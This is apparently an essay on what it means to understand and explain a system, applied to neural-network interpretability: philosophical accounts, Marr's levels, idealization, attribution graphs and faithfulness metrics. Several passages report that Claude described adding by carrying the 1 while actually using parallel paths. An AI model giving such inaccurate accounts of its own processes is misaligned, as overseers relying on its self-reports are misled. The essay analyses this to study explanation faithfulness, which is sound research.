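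*Broad effects of shallow understanding* found that trying to explain one thing also lowered people's ratings of their understanding of unrelated things. This complicates the usual interpretation of the falling ratings, which is that people discover gaps in their knowledge of zippers when they try to explain a zipper. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* concludes that a failed explanation both exposes gaps in knowledge of that item and temporarily makes people feel less knowledgeable about most other things. The drop was related to how far people's explanations fell short of their first ratings only for the items they had tried to explain. So part of the effect is a general loss of confidence, but the experiments still show that people often can't give the explanations they thought they could.

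Training doesn't obviously protect people from the illusion that they understand more than they do. Gaviria and Corredor report that graduates overestimate how well they can explain topics from their own field, but not how well they can explain everyday topics. Ylikoski argues that scientists are in a worse position than Rozenblit and Keil's participants, because nobody can give them the correct explanation afterwards. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, questions whether scientists in general suffer from the illusion, because all scientific explanations are incomplete and scientists who treat theirs as provisional know this. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats every gap in an explanation as an illusion, but scientists can know that their explanations are incomplete and still misjudge how much is missing.

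### Knowing an explanation or being able to use it

Michael Strevens argues that there is "no understanding without explanation". He holds that someone understands a phenomenon if they grasp a correct explanation of it. The accounts in the previous chapter are rival theories of what makes an explanation correct. For Strevens, grasping an explanation takes more than knowing that its sentences are true, since a student can know on a teacher's authority that a sentence about quantum fields is true without grasping what it says.

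Kareem Khalifa treats understanding as closer to ordinary knowledge. He thinks it comes in degrees, which Wei lists as minimal, everyday, typical for a scientist, and ideal. A person understands something better by learning more of the correct explanations and how they fit together, or by getting better grounds for believing them, as scientists do when they compare an explanation with plausible rivals. On this view, someone who has read that Claude's Texas features helped it answer "Austin" understands that answer a little. The researchers who swapped in California features understand it better, because they tested the explanation against the rival explanation that the model had memorised the answer.

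Alison Hills thinks that understanding why something is so requires a set of abilities, which she calls cognitive control. They include following someone else's explanation, giving one in your own words, and drawing the right conclusion from the reasons. You must also be able to do this in similar cases, where the reasons and conclusion differ slightly. The child in the fire example can't, and would have to guess if the parent asked whether a damaged phone charger could also start a fire. Khalifa responds to views of this kind by arguing that the abilities are nothing special, because anyone who knows an explanation well enough to evaluate it scientifically already has them.

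If Khalifa is right about that, the two views will usually agree about who understands what. They differ mainly over whether the knowledge or the abilities come first, and a test of understanding doesn't have to settle that. Either way, abilities are easier to test. Ylikoski, following Wittgenstein, makes this point about understanding in general: we judge whether people understand something by how well they can control, predict and explain it, without having to guess what is in their heads. Other things being equal, people who can handle a wider range of cases have a deeper understanding.

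Henk de Regt calls a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences without doing exact calculations. His best-known example is Ludwig Boltzmann's picture of a gas as a swarm of molecules. Heating a gas in a closed container makes its molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure must rise. Anyone who has this picture can see that the pressure will rise before calculating by how much. Intelligibility in this sense depends on the scientists' skills as well as on the theory, so a theory can be intelligible to one group of scientists and not to another.

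De Regt therefore gives understanding a role in science that doesn't depend on the feeling of understanding. He accused Trout of dismissing understanding as irrelevant or even dangerous, a charge that *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* (2022) calls a fundamental misinterpretation. Their positions are compatible on the main point, which is that scientists can check whether someone sees what a theory implies in a way they can't check a feeling that the theory makes sense. But an intelligible theory may be false, and philosophers disagree about whether it can then provide understanding.

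The full trace of the digit network fails de Regt's test for any human user, because without repeating the whole calculation, nobody can tell from the trace how a shorter top stroke on a 7 would change the output.

### The zip file

Daniel Wilkenfeld suggests that people understand something to the extent that they can derive a lot of useful information about it from a compact, accurate representation. This would explain why a long list of unconnected facts doesn't amount to understanding, and why a formula or a good diagram can help so much.

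Zip files are an obvious problem for any simple version of this view. Suppose someone records the digit network's answers to 10,000 images in a table and zips it. The zip program replaces repeated stretches with references to earlier ones and gives common symbols shorter codes. The zip file is shorter than the table and contains the same information, but it is harder to read. To find the network's answer for a particular image, a person has to unzip the file and look in the table.

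Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a definition of understanding that could apply to machines as well as people. It requires an agent's internal model to capture real patterns. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he counts a pattern as real if its description is shorter than a list of the data and also supports predictions that are much better than chance. The zip file can't be used to predict anything about an image that isn't in the table. A rule such as "it answers 7 when there is a horizontal stroke at the top and no closed loop", if it were true of the network, would be far shorter than the table and would cover new images too.

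But prediction isn't enough for human understanding either. The network's weights and biases compress its behaviour enormously and predict it perfectly, yet a person holding a printout of them understands almost nothing. Wilkenfeld can reply that the printout is useless to this person because they can't extract the relevant information in a reasonable time. That reply seems right, but it makes Wilkenfeld's account depend on what the person can do, much as Hills's does. Compression then helps explain how people with limited memories have the abilities that understanding requires, and a short description matters only if it gives people some of those abilities.

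A recent mathematical proof raises the same problem on a much larger scale. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof the day after the announcement.

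Alpöge himself admits that he does not yet understand all the arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he acknowledged limited mastery of some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms, which are highly symmetrical functions used in number theory. In a post quoted in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he said he had released only the code because he couldn't produce anything readable, and described the code as "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

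Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but most had assumed so for decades and wanted a proof for other reasons. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes Terence Tao as saying in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because solving them should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. A computer can check a proof without anyone learning what the new connection is.

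Scientists often accept results they don't understand. Keil gives the example of brain-imaging researchers who know little about how the scanner's signals are processed and rely on colleagues who understand it. Normally someone understands each step, but for some parts of Alpöge's proof, there may currently be no one who does, only a program that has checked the step.

Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that a team of mathematicians has made the proof more than 220 times shorter, cutting it to about 76,000 lines. This is progress, because a determined specialist could read that much code, but they would still have to work out which ideas make the proof succeed and which lines are routine. A good sign that mathematicians understood the proof would be the ability to adapt its method to a related problem, which is on Hills's list.

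### Testing whether someone understands a network

These accounts suggest that someone who understands how a network produces some behaviour should be able to predict what it will do in new cases, say what effect a given change would have, and apply the explanation to a related behaviour. They should also be able to do most of this without running the network, because anyone with a copy can run it to get perfect predictions without understanding how it works.

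Claude, for example, adds numbers using one path for the approximate size of the answer and another for its last digit. Someone who understands this explanation should expect the model to handle 47 + 38 in the same way. They should also expect that damage to the last-digit path would produce answers such as 93 or 96 for 36 + 59, while damage to the other path would be more likely to produce an answer that ends in 5 but is much too large or too small. They should be able to describe a similar mechanism for subtraction and an experiment that would reveal it. If any of these predictions is wrong, either the person has misunderstood the explanation or the explanation is flawed. If several people who have studied the explanation make the same wrong prediction, the flaw is more likely to be in the explanation.

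A short test of this kind can be quite informative when the subject is a person. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) observe in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that someone who can explain a thing can usually also predict and control it, so we can infer one ability from another. They argue that this inference is unsafe for language models, in which many separate mechanisms contribute to the output. Claude's story about carrying the 1 is an example.

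*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people predict its outputs and notice its mistakes. The experiments had 3,800 participants and used simple models that estimated the prices of New York apartments from either two facts or eight. Some participants could see how the model weighted each fact, and others saw only its estimates. People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were better at predicting its estimates. But people who could see a model's weights were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, for example about an apartment with an unusual combination of rooms, apparently because they had too much information to attend to.

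Those models were far simpler than a neural network. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested explanations of networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted from personal data whether someone had a high income. Participants predicted the network's outputs before and after seeing explanations, and the improvement in their accuracy measured how much the explanations had helped. In one version, they predicted outputs for new inputs without seeing explanations of those inputs, which might have given the answer away. In another, they saw an input and the network's output, then predicted the output after a specific change to the input.

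Few of the five types of explanation that Hase and Bansal tested clearly helped. A method called LIME, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the output, improved people's predictions for the personal data but not clearly for the reviews. Explanations that compared an input with similar examples helped people predict the effects of changes. Participants also rated the quality of the explanations, but their ratings did not predict which ones had helped them. This is the problem Trout described, measured here on explanations of neural networks. We can't tell from this study whether circuit diagrams would do better, because its explanations mostly described how outputs depended on inputs, not the steps in between.

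## How much may an explanation leave out or distort?

A usable explanation of a network has to be far shorter than a full trace of its computation, so its writer must decide what to leave out. Abstraction means omitting details, as when someone mentions the horizontal stroke at the top of an image without listing its pixels. Idealization means deliberately saying something false to simplify, as when physicists treat gas molecules as points with no size. Scientists routinely do both, but an abstraction can omit a detail that matters, and an idealization can lead to wrong predictions.

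### Levels of description

In 1973, the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a well-known argument for leaving details out of explanations. A square peg slightly less than an inch across goes through a one-inch square hole in a board but not through a one-inch round hole, because its diagonal is about 1.4 inches. In principle, one could deduce this from a description of every elementary particle in the peg and the board. Putnam held that this deduction would not explain anything, because it would bury the relevant features in irrelevant information. Lugg, in *Putnam on reductionism*, answers that one could still call every deduction an explanation and say only that this one isn't revealing. On either view, the geometry is more useful to someone who wants to understand why the peg fits through one hole and not the other.

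The geometric explanation works only if the peg is rigid, since a rubber peg might squeeze through the round hole. The peg's rigidity depends on its particles, so we can ignore them only as long as they keep the peg rigid.

Marr (1982), a neuroscientist who studied vision, gave the most influential account of how descriptions at different levels fit together. His example is a cash register. At the first level, we explain what the machine computes and why. It adds prices, and addition is the right operation because it is defined by the rules people expect a shop to follow. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order in which goods reach the cashier shouldn't affect the bill, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. At the second level, we explain how the machine represents numbers and what procedure it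 uses to add them, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. The third level is the physical machinery, which can differ even when the procedure is the same, since a child with a pencil may add the same way the register does.

Marr thought that the levels were only loosely connected, so some phenomena need explaining at only one or two of them. The afterimage people see after staring at a light bulb mainly has to do with the physical machinery of vision. But some line drawings of a cube seem to flip between two orientations, and few people would accept an explanation that mentioned only nerve cells and left out that the drawing fits two different solid shapes.

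Claude said it added 36 and 59 by the school method, but it used two parallel paths. Both compute the same sum, so its account was right at the first level and wrong at the second. The mistake may not matter to someone who only wants to know what the model computed, but it should matter to someone who wants to predict the model's errors because, as Marr observed, different procedures tend to fail in very different ways.

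*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to language models. For the first level it starts from the training objective, predicting the next token, which is known because people chose it. It argues that a model trained this way should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where this ought to make no difference. When researchers asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and only 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. This explanation leaves out everything inside the network and still gives a decent account of why GPT-4 did better with 30 than with 29. It doesn't explain how GPT-4 counted, which is a question for the second level.

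Ku and colleagues place artificial neurons and circuits at Marr's third level, implementation. But an engineer might say that the weights already describe a procedure, and that the third level is the computer chip that runs it. Marr's scheme doesn't determine which view is right or how much detail to give within a level. It is more useful for identifying which question someone is asking.

### Causes in proportion to their effects

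Interventionists propose describing a cause just specifically enough to account for its effect, a criterion they call proportionality. In the stock example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet card. We can correctly say that it pecked because the card was scarlet or because it was red, but the second explanation seems better, since any other shade of red would have had the same effect. Woodward has argued that proportionality can justify this preference for the more general description.

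Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that proportionality gives no reason to prefer "red" to "scarlet" when explaining why a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecked at a scarlet card. An interventionist explanation compares the actual cause with some alternative, and the theory hardly restricts what the alternative may be. If the alternative is cyan, changing the card from scarlet to cyan would stop the pecking, so each colour goes with one outcome, as proportionality requires. "Red rather than some other colour" meets the requirement equally well.

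Requiring an explanation to cover all the circumstances in which the pigeon would or wouldn't peck makes red a better explanation than scarlet, but it also leads to explanations that nobody would offer. Suppose the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had given it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum with electricity. The best explanation would then be that the pigeon saw red, or got food, or felt a tickle, or received a current. Similarly, if an ecologist blames a shortage of rabbits on a boom in foxes, a better explanation by this standard would be that there was a boom in foxes, or a flood, or rabbit flu, or an earthquake.

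Franklin-Hall also considers a preference for causal claims that hold in many background conditions. This preference doesn't rule out the long list. Each item on the list needs conditions of its own (the red card works only if there is enough light), but one can add those conditions to the list, and the claim then holds whatever the background. The same problem arises for the digit network. "The image is one of those that the network classifies as a 7" is perfectly proportional to the network's answer and covers every possible image, but it is worthless as an explanation.

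Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, defends interventionism by appealing to its view that explanations are for identifying changes that would have led to a different outcome. People who learn that the pigeon saw red know what they could have changed. If they learn only that it saw red, got food, or felt a tickle, they don't know which of these happened, so they don't know what to change.

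This is a good reason to prefer "red", but it assumes that colour, food and tickling are separate things. Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists need some limit on which variables an explanation may use. The limit could come from how the world is divided up or from human interests, such as which variables people can control. In the pigeon example, common sense supplies a list of suitable variables, but researchers who look inside a neural network have no such list to start from.

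### Experiments on a video-game chip

A study of a machine that engineers understand completely suggests what happens when researchers experiment without a good list of parts. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a near-identical sibling of the one in an Atari games console. Another team had already photographed the chip and worked out the connections between its 3,510 transistors, and a simulator could compute the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording used the simulator to start up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which they treated as three behaviours of an animal. They could record all of the chip's activity, at about 1.5 gigabytes per second, and disable any part of it.

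In one experiment, they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each of three games would still start. For 1,565 transistors, this made no difference. For another 1,560, it stopped all three games. The other 385 each stopped only one or two. Even a transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong is not specific to that game, because each transistor does a small job in some general-purpose component, such as a circuit that adds two binary digits.

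The other analyses had similar problems. An algorithm that sorted transistors by their connections found several types, although the chip physically has only one. Some transistors switched on more often at certain levels of screen brightness, but the five that Jonas and Kording used as examples had no direct role in setting the brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the chip's rhythms were only by-products of its computation. A statistical method for detecting influence correctly found some effects, such as that of the registers (which store numbers the chip is working on) on the accumulator (which holds results), but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

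This falls far short of what engineering students learn about such a chip. They learn that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then either changes its stored numbers or communicates with the outside world. If the instruction is to add, the arithmetic unit adds two stored numbers. That unit contains simple adders made of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors.

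The disabling experiment produced true causal claims. Removing certain transistors stops Donkey Kong from starting, and an interventionist has to count this as some explanation of why the game runs. But transistors were the wrong variables, because starting Donkey Kong involves many different operations and a single transistor is too small a part to have an interesting role in any of them. Jonas and Kording think the experiment could have been more informative if the chip had repeated one mathematical operation. They also think a hypothesis about the chip's structure would be reasonably easy to test if someone had the right one. These experiments gave little help in finding it.

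The study is a limited warning about neural networks, because Jonas and Kording deliberately used the methods naively, studied only how the games start, and disabled one transistor at a time. Networks are also harder to study than the chip in one respect. Engineers designed the 6502 with tidy components, so a method that doesn't find them has failed, but a method that finds none in a neural network may be right, since the network may not have any.

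### False on purpose

Michael Strevens has a procedure for deciding what to leave out. It starts with everything that causally influenced an event, written as a deduction from causes to effects. One then removes or weakens each premise as long as the resulting premises still entail the event. For example, when a rock breaks a window, its exact speed and angle influence where each splinter lands. But explaining only why the window broke requires just the premise that the rock was heavy and fast enough, so the exact figures can be left out. The remaining premises describe what made a difference to whether the window broke.

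Strevens also has an answer to the long lists that trouble interventionists. One could weaken the premises further, to say that either a rock or a sonic boom hit the window, and they would still entail that it broke. He rules this out by requiring that the cases covered by a single description have similar underlying physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports complaints that this requirement is vague and that it counts against explanations scientists seem happy with. For example, ecologists use the same equations for many physically different pairs of predators and prey, such as lions and zebras, and spiders and flies. On Strevens's account, these explanations are not very deep on their own. Angela Potochnik objects that the ecologists who use them don't seem to agree.

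On Strevens's view, a falsehood does no harm if it concerns something that made no difference. The usual example is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

Here P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. To derive the law, textbooks treat molecules as points that don't attract each other, and some simple derivations also assume that molecules never collide with each other. Real molecules have a size, attract each other and collide billions of times a second, but in a thin gas this makes almost no difference to the pressure. Strevens adds that readers can learn from such assumptions which factors didn't matter.

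The difference is larger in a dense gas. The van der Waals equation corrects for the size of the molecules, with a constant b, and for their attraction, with a constant a:

P = nRT/(V − nb) − an²/V²

For one mole of carbon dioxide at 25 °C in 24.8 litres, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 1 bar, and the corrected equation gives about 0.4% less. For the same gas compressed into half a litre, the ideal gas law gives about 50 bar and the corrected equation about 40.

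Catherine Elgin and Potochnik give falsehoods a more important role than Strevens does. Elgin calls the useful ones "felicitous falsehoods". She thinks the ideal gas helps people understand real gases because it displays features that real gases share but that are hard to make out among all the details. It only has to be true enough for the purpose, and she doesn't expect scientists to replace all such falsehoods eventually. Potochnik argues in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) that scientists idealize even when the factors they ignore make a considerable difference, because they are interested in one causal pattern among many. Attraction between molecules affected the pressure of the compressed carbon dioxide, so Strevens would have to say that the ideal gas law misses part of the explanation. Potochnik could still accept the law as a way of showing how heating raises the pressure,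 since heating raises it in the dense gas too.

Other philosophers, including Jonathan Kvanvig and Moti Mizrahi, reply that people can understand something while holding false beliefs about minor matters, as long as the core of what they believe is true. For a gas, the core is Boltzmann's picture of how moving molecules produce pressure, which chemists who use the ideal gas law believe. Although the law treats molecules as points, these chemists believe only that the size of molecules hardly matters in a thin gas, which is true. Elgin responds that idealizations are often central to a theory, so we can't treat all of them as minor.

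For a thin gas, I would expect the two sides to agree on every fact about the molecules.

When chemists assume that the molecules of a gas have no size and don't attract each other, the assumption is false but safe, because they know the longer true statement that could replace it. That statement is that molecules do have a size and attract each other, and that this changes the pressure by less than half a percent. People who simplify neural networks often don't know the equivalent statement.

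### Must a simplified explanation be wrong?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin criticized simplified explanations in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She objected mainly to training a second, simpler model to imitate an opaque one and then presenting the simple model as an explanation. If the simple model matched the original perfectly, she argued, nobody would need the original, so the simple model must be wrong in some cases. If it is wrong about 10% of cases, people who receive an explanation can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

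One of Rudin's examples was COMPAS, a secret program that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores and concluded that the scores depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin suspected that COMPAS used age in a more complicated way than the simple model allowed. If so, the apparent dependence on race could be a product of the simple model. For decisions this important, she advised using models that people can read in the first place.

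Will Fleisher answers this kind of objection in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). He compares the simple models to idealized models in science, which misrepresent their subject but still help people understand it. So a simple model isn't a mere rationalization just because it works differently from the original.

Fleisher is right that an explanation can be wrong in places and still be useful. Rudin's argument also applies only to explanations that produce answers of their own. The claim that the digit network uses the top stroke to tell a 7 from a 1 leaves a lot out, but may contain nothing false. However, physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails and by how much, and people lack such knowledge about many of these simple models. Outsiders lacked it in the case of COMPAS, and the suspected error concerned race, which was exactly what people wanted to know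 about.

### Replacement models and the Dallas question

Anthropic's researchers also used an imitation to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, but theirs imitates the model's internal steps as well as its outputs. They call it a replacement model. They use it to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which on the way to an answer, in roughly these steps:

1. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce what the original's layers add when they transform information in place. It has millions of features, and the training discourages it from using more than a few at a time, so that people can examine the active ones and label them.
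2. They run the original model on a prompt and record how it moved information between positions in the text. They build this record into the replacement model, along with a correction wherever its activations differ from the original's. For this one prompt, the replacement now gives the same output as the original.
3. With all this fixed, they can calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later feature and to the output, by multiplying and adding.
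4. They remove features and connections that contributed little, and group related features by hand.
5. They test the resulting graph by changing the activations of features in the original model.

For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. It also had a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. Researchers tested this graph by replacing the Texas features with California ones, which made Claude answer "Sacramento".

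Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the graph is primarily an explanation of the replacement model and applies to Claude only if the replacement is faithful. Researchers judge faithfulness by whether the two models' outputs match, which could happen even if the models worked differently. Šekrst and Geld compare this to biologists' use of model organisms. The swap makes the problem less serious, because Claude itself answered "Sacramento", and a replacement that badly misrepresented Claude would tend to predict effects that didn't appear. The problem partly remains, because the features the researchers manipulated belong to the replacement.

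The graph also leaves much unexplained. The corrections represent activity the replacement failed to reproduce, and nobody knows what they mean. Because the researchers copy the movement of information from the original model, the graph can't explain why the information moved as it did. Without corrections, a replacement for a smaller model predicted the same next token as that model only about half the time. The researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the Dallas question is one of the successes.

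More recently, Anthropic's researchers have trained models to translate the activations at one layer into a short English description and then back into activations. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the original activations. Šekrst and Geld object that this percentage measures how closely the reconstructions match the original activations, not whether the descriptions are true. A description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

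### Simplifications that fail on new inputs

A simplified model can match a network closely on familiar inputs and still fail on new ones. Dan Friedman and colleagues showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained transformers on controlled tasks, including closing nested brackets in the right order and completing computer code. They then simplified the networks with common methods for making activations readable, such as keeping only the directions in which the activations vary most or grouping similar activations into clusters.

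The simplified versions approximated the original networks well on inputs like the training data, but less well on inputs that differed systematically from it, such as more deeply nested brackets. Sometimes the original network handled these new inputs and the simplified version failed. In other cases the simplified version did better, so a researcher who studied only that version would have thought the network had learned a more general rule than it had.

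These were small networks with artificial tasks, and the size of the gap could be quite different in a large language model. But newer methods have a similar problem. To label a feature, people look for what the inputs that activate it most have in common, then check how well the label predicts the feature's activity on other text. As Šekrst and Geld explain, this check can't distinguish a label that describes what the feature does from one that describes something correlated with it, and the second kind may fail when the data change.

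### When is an omission harmless?

Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, give an example of a harmful omission. Someone explains John's heart disease by his high cholesterol, without saying which kind of cholesterol it is. The explanation is correct for John, whose cholesterol is the low-density kind, a major risk factor for heart disease. But high-density cholesterol is largely harmless, so anyone who applied the explanation to a patient with that kind would be wrong.

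"Cholesterol" leaves out the kind of cholesterol, and "red" leaves out the shade of the pigeon's card. As long as the card is red, its shade makes no difference to whether the pigeon pecks, but the kind of cholesterol makes a difference even when the level is high. This suggests that an omission is harmless if varying what was left out, while holding fixed everything the explanation cites, doesn't change the answer to the question in any case where people will rely on the explanation. Similarly, a falsehood is harmless if replacing it with the truth doesn't change the answer. By this rule, chemists who can tolerate an error of half a percent can ignore the size of carbon dioxide molecules and the attraction between them at 1 bar, but not at 40 bar.

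Applying the rule to the Dallas question would take a different experiment from the swap. The swap changed something the explanation cites and showed that it mattered. It also showed that the direct path from Dallas was too weak to keep the answer at "Austin". To test the omissions more thoroughly, researchers could hold the Texas and "capital" features fixed while replacing Dallas with Houston, rewording the question, or substituting corrections taken from other prompts. If the model kept answering "Austin", this would be good evidence that the graph omits nothing important to that answer.

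The rule has limits in practice because people can give a language model any text, and nobody can check every case in which they might rely on an explanation. Friedman's results show that an explanation's success on familiar inputs is weak evidence that it will succeed on unfamiliar ones. A researcher who has tested an explanation only on short English questions about American cities should claim only that its omissions are harmless for such questions.

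Testing omissions one at a time can also mislead. Jonas and Kording could remove any one of 1,565 transistors without stopping a game, but removing all of them at once might have stopped it. Parts of a neural network can also compensate for each other, so each seems unimportant when tested alone. Researchers therefore need to test omissions together, but there are far too many combinations to try them all.

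Finally, an explanation can pass the test and still be empty. Suppose we say that the digit network answers 7 because the image is one of those it classifies as a 7. This passes, because if we hold that fact fixed, nothing else about the image can change the answer. To exclude such explanations, we also have to require that people can recognise the cause without first looking up the network's answer, as they can with a horizontal stroke at the top of an image.

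## What makes an explanation faithful to a network?

Claude's account of carrying the 1 is convincing because people learn to add that way, but that isn't evidence that Claude does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse plausibility with faithfulness when they evaluate explanations. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output.

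This confusion can do harm. Suppose a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation describes how the program made the prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge has no reason to doubt it, and Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst outcome. They would hold the readable models that Rudin recommends to the same standard, because the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also has to be tested.

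People can't test an explanation's faithfulness by judging whether it looks right, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject measuring faithfulness by how well people perform a task with an explanation's help. They imagine a system that highlights the words that supposedly mattered to a model, but actually highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the model only when the highlighting looked sensible, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Likewise, in experiments like Hase and Bansal's, where people predict a network's outputs, an explanation can improve the predictions without describing how the network works.

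An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore consider it unproductive to declare a method of explanation unfaithful after finding one counterexample, as researchers have often done. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular range of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose. To measure degrees of faithfulness, researchers have to decide what an explanation should match.

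### Matching outputs and matching steps

Many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identified this assumption without endorsing it. It is false in general, because different correct methods of addition give the same answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which means that an explanation predicts the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, which means that its steps match the network's steps. As an explanation of how Claude adds, the method taught in school has perfect behavioural faithfulness for sums that Claude gets right, but poor explanatory faithfulness.

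Under one definition, an explanation E is faithful to a network M, over some set of data, to the extent that the activations E predicts at each layer closely match M's. For example, if the explanation is that a certain neuron in a digit-recognition network detects a stroke at the top of the image, it should predict how active that neuron is for each image.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a trained network contains an implicit explanation for researchers to match. They call this the "ur-explanation", an idealised account of the network's behaviour in terms of its own learned structure. To defend this, they adapt an argument that philosophers use to justify belief in unobservable things like electrons. Scientific theories make accurate new predictions, which would be a miracle if the theories were far from true. By the same reasoning, a network that succeeds on new data probably has internal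 representations that correspond to real structure in the world. They also argue that if a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm what those activations represent, this success would be a remarkable coincidence unless the explanation were close to the network's own.

The strength of this argument depends on the tests behind it. Friedman's simplified transformers matched the originals well on familiar inputs but failed on more deeply nested brackets, so a close match can occur without a miracle when the test inputs are too similar. Predicting every layer under intervention is much harder to do by luck, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the statistical tests researchers actually run may be far too weak. They also accept that some networks have memorised answers or rely on unreliable shortcuts, in which case the implicit explanation may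 not be very interesting.

They also assert, in a single sentence, that the implicit explanation is unique, but the argument about miracles doesn't establish this. Suppose a layer receives two numbers, a and b, and its two activations are a + b and a − b. One researcher says that the layer computes a sum and a difference. Another says that it stores a and b in a different format, since half the sum of the activations is a and half their difference is b. Both explanations predict every activation exactly. To count them as the same explanation in different words, we would need a rule for when two explanations are the same, and the definition doesn't provide one.

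An explanation can be faithful without being the only faithful one. Several descriptions may fit Claude's two paths for addition equally well, but "Claude carries the 1" is not one of them.

Layers may also be the wrong units to match. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, a paper that Ayonrinde co-wrote, note that designers can often spread the same computation over more layers or fit it into fewer. They propose dividing a network into functional parts instead, and requiring the explanation of each part to be detailed enough to reconstruct what that part does:

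d(f, f*) ≤ ε

Here f is what the part computes, f* is the reconstruction, d measures the distance between them, and ε is the largest acceptable error. Researchers have to choose d, ε, and the inputs on which to compare f with f*. A full trace would pass any such test, so Gauderis and colleagues look for the least complex explanation with an error of at most ε. An explanation in terms of Texas and capitals contains no activations to compare, so it also needs an alignment map, which matches activations to parts of the explanation.

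### Deleting words to test an explanation

Many common measures of faithfulness are simpler and look only at inputs and outputs. They apply to explanations that highlight the important parts of an input or give each part a number for its importance. Let s(x) be the score that a network gives its answer for an input x, such as a probability, and let R be the words that an explanation highlights. Two of the measures are:

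sufficiency = s(x) − s(only the words in R)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the words in R)

A low sufficiency score is good, despite the name, because the highlighted words then support the answer almost as well as the whole text does. A high comprehensiveness score is also good, because the answer loses support without them.

A third measure, infidelity, applies to explanations that assign numbers. If φ lists the importance of each part of the input, and I is a change that someone subtracts from the input, then

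infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

The term φ·I multiplies each part's importance by the change to that part and adds up the results. The sum is the drop in the score that the explanation predicts, and the square brackets contain the actual drop. Lower infidelity is better because it means the predicted drop is closer to the actual one.

Suppose a network gives a film review a score of 1 if it contains "superb" or "moving", and 0 otherwise. For a review that contains both words, the explanation highlights only "superb". Keeping only that word leaves the score at 1, so sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, the best possible result. Deleting it also leaves the score at 1, because "moving" is still there, so comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible result.

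Suppose another network gives a score of 1 only if a review contains both "not" and "bad", and the explanation highlights only "not". The score falls to 0 whether we keep only "not" or delete it. Sufficiency is therefore 1, the worst result, and comprehensiveness is 1, the best. Highlighting both words gets the best result on both measures in both examples, so neither measure shows whether one word would have been enough.

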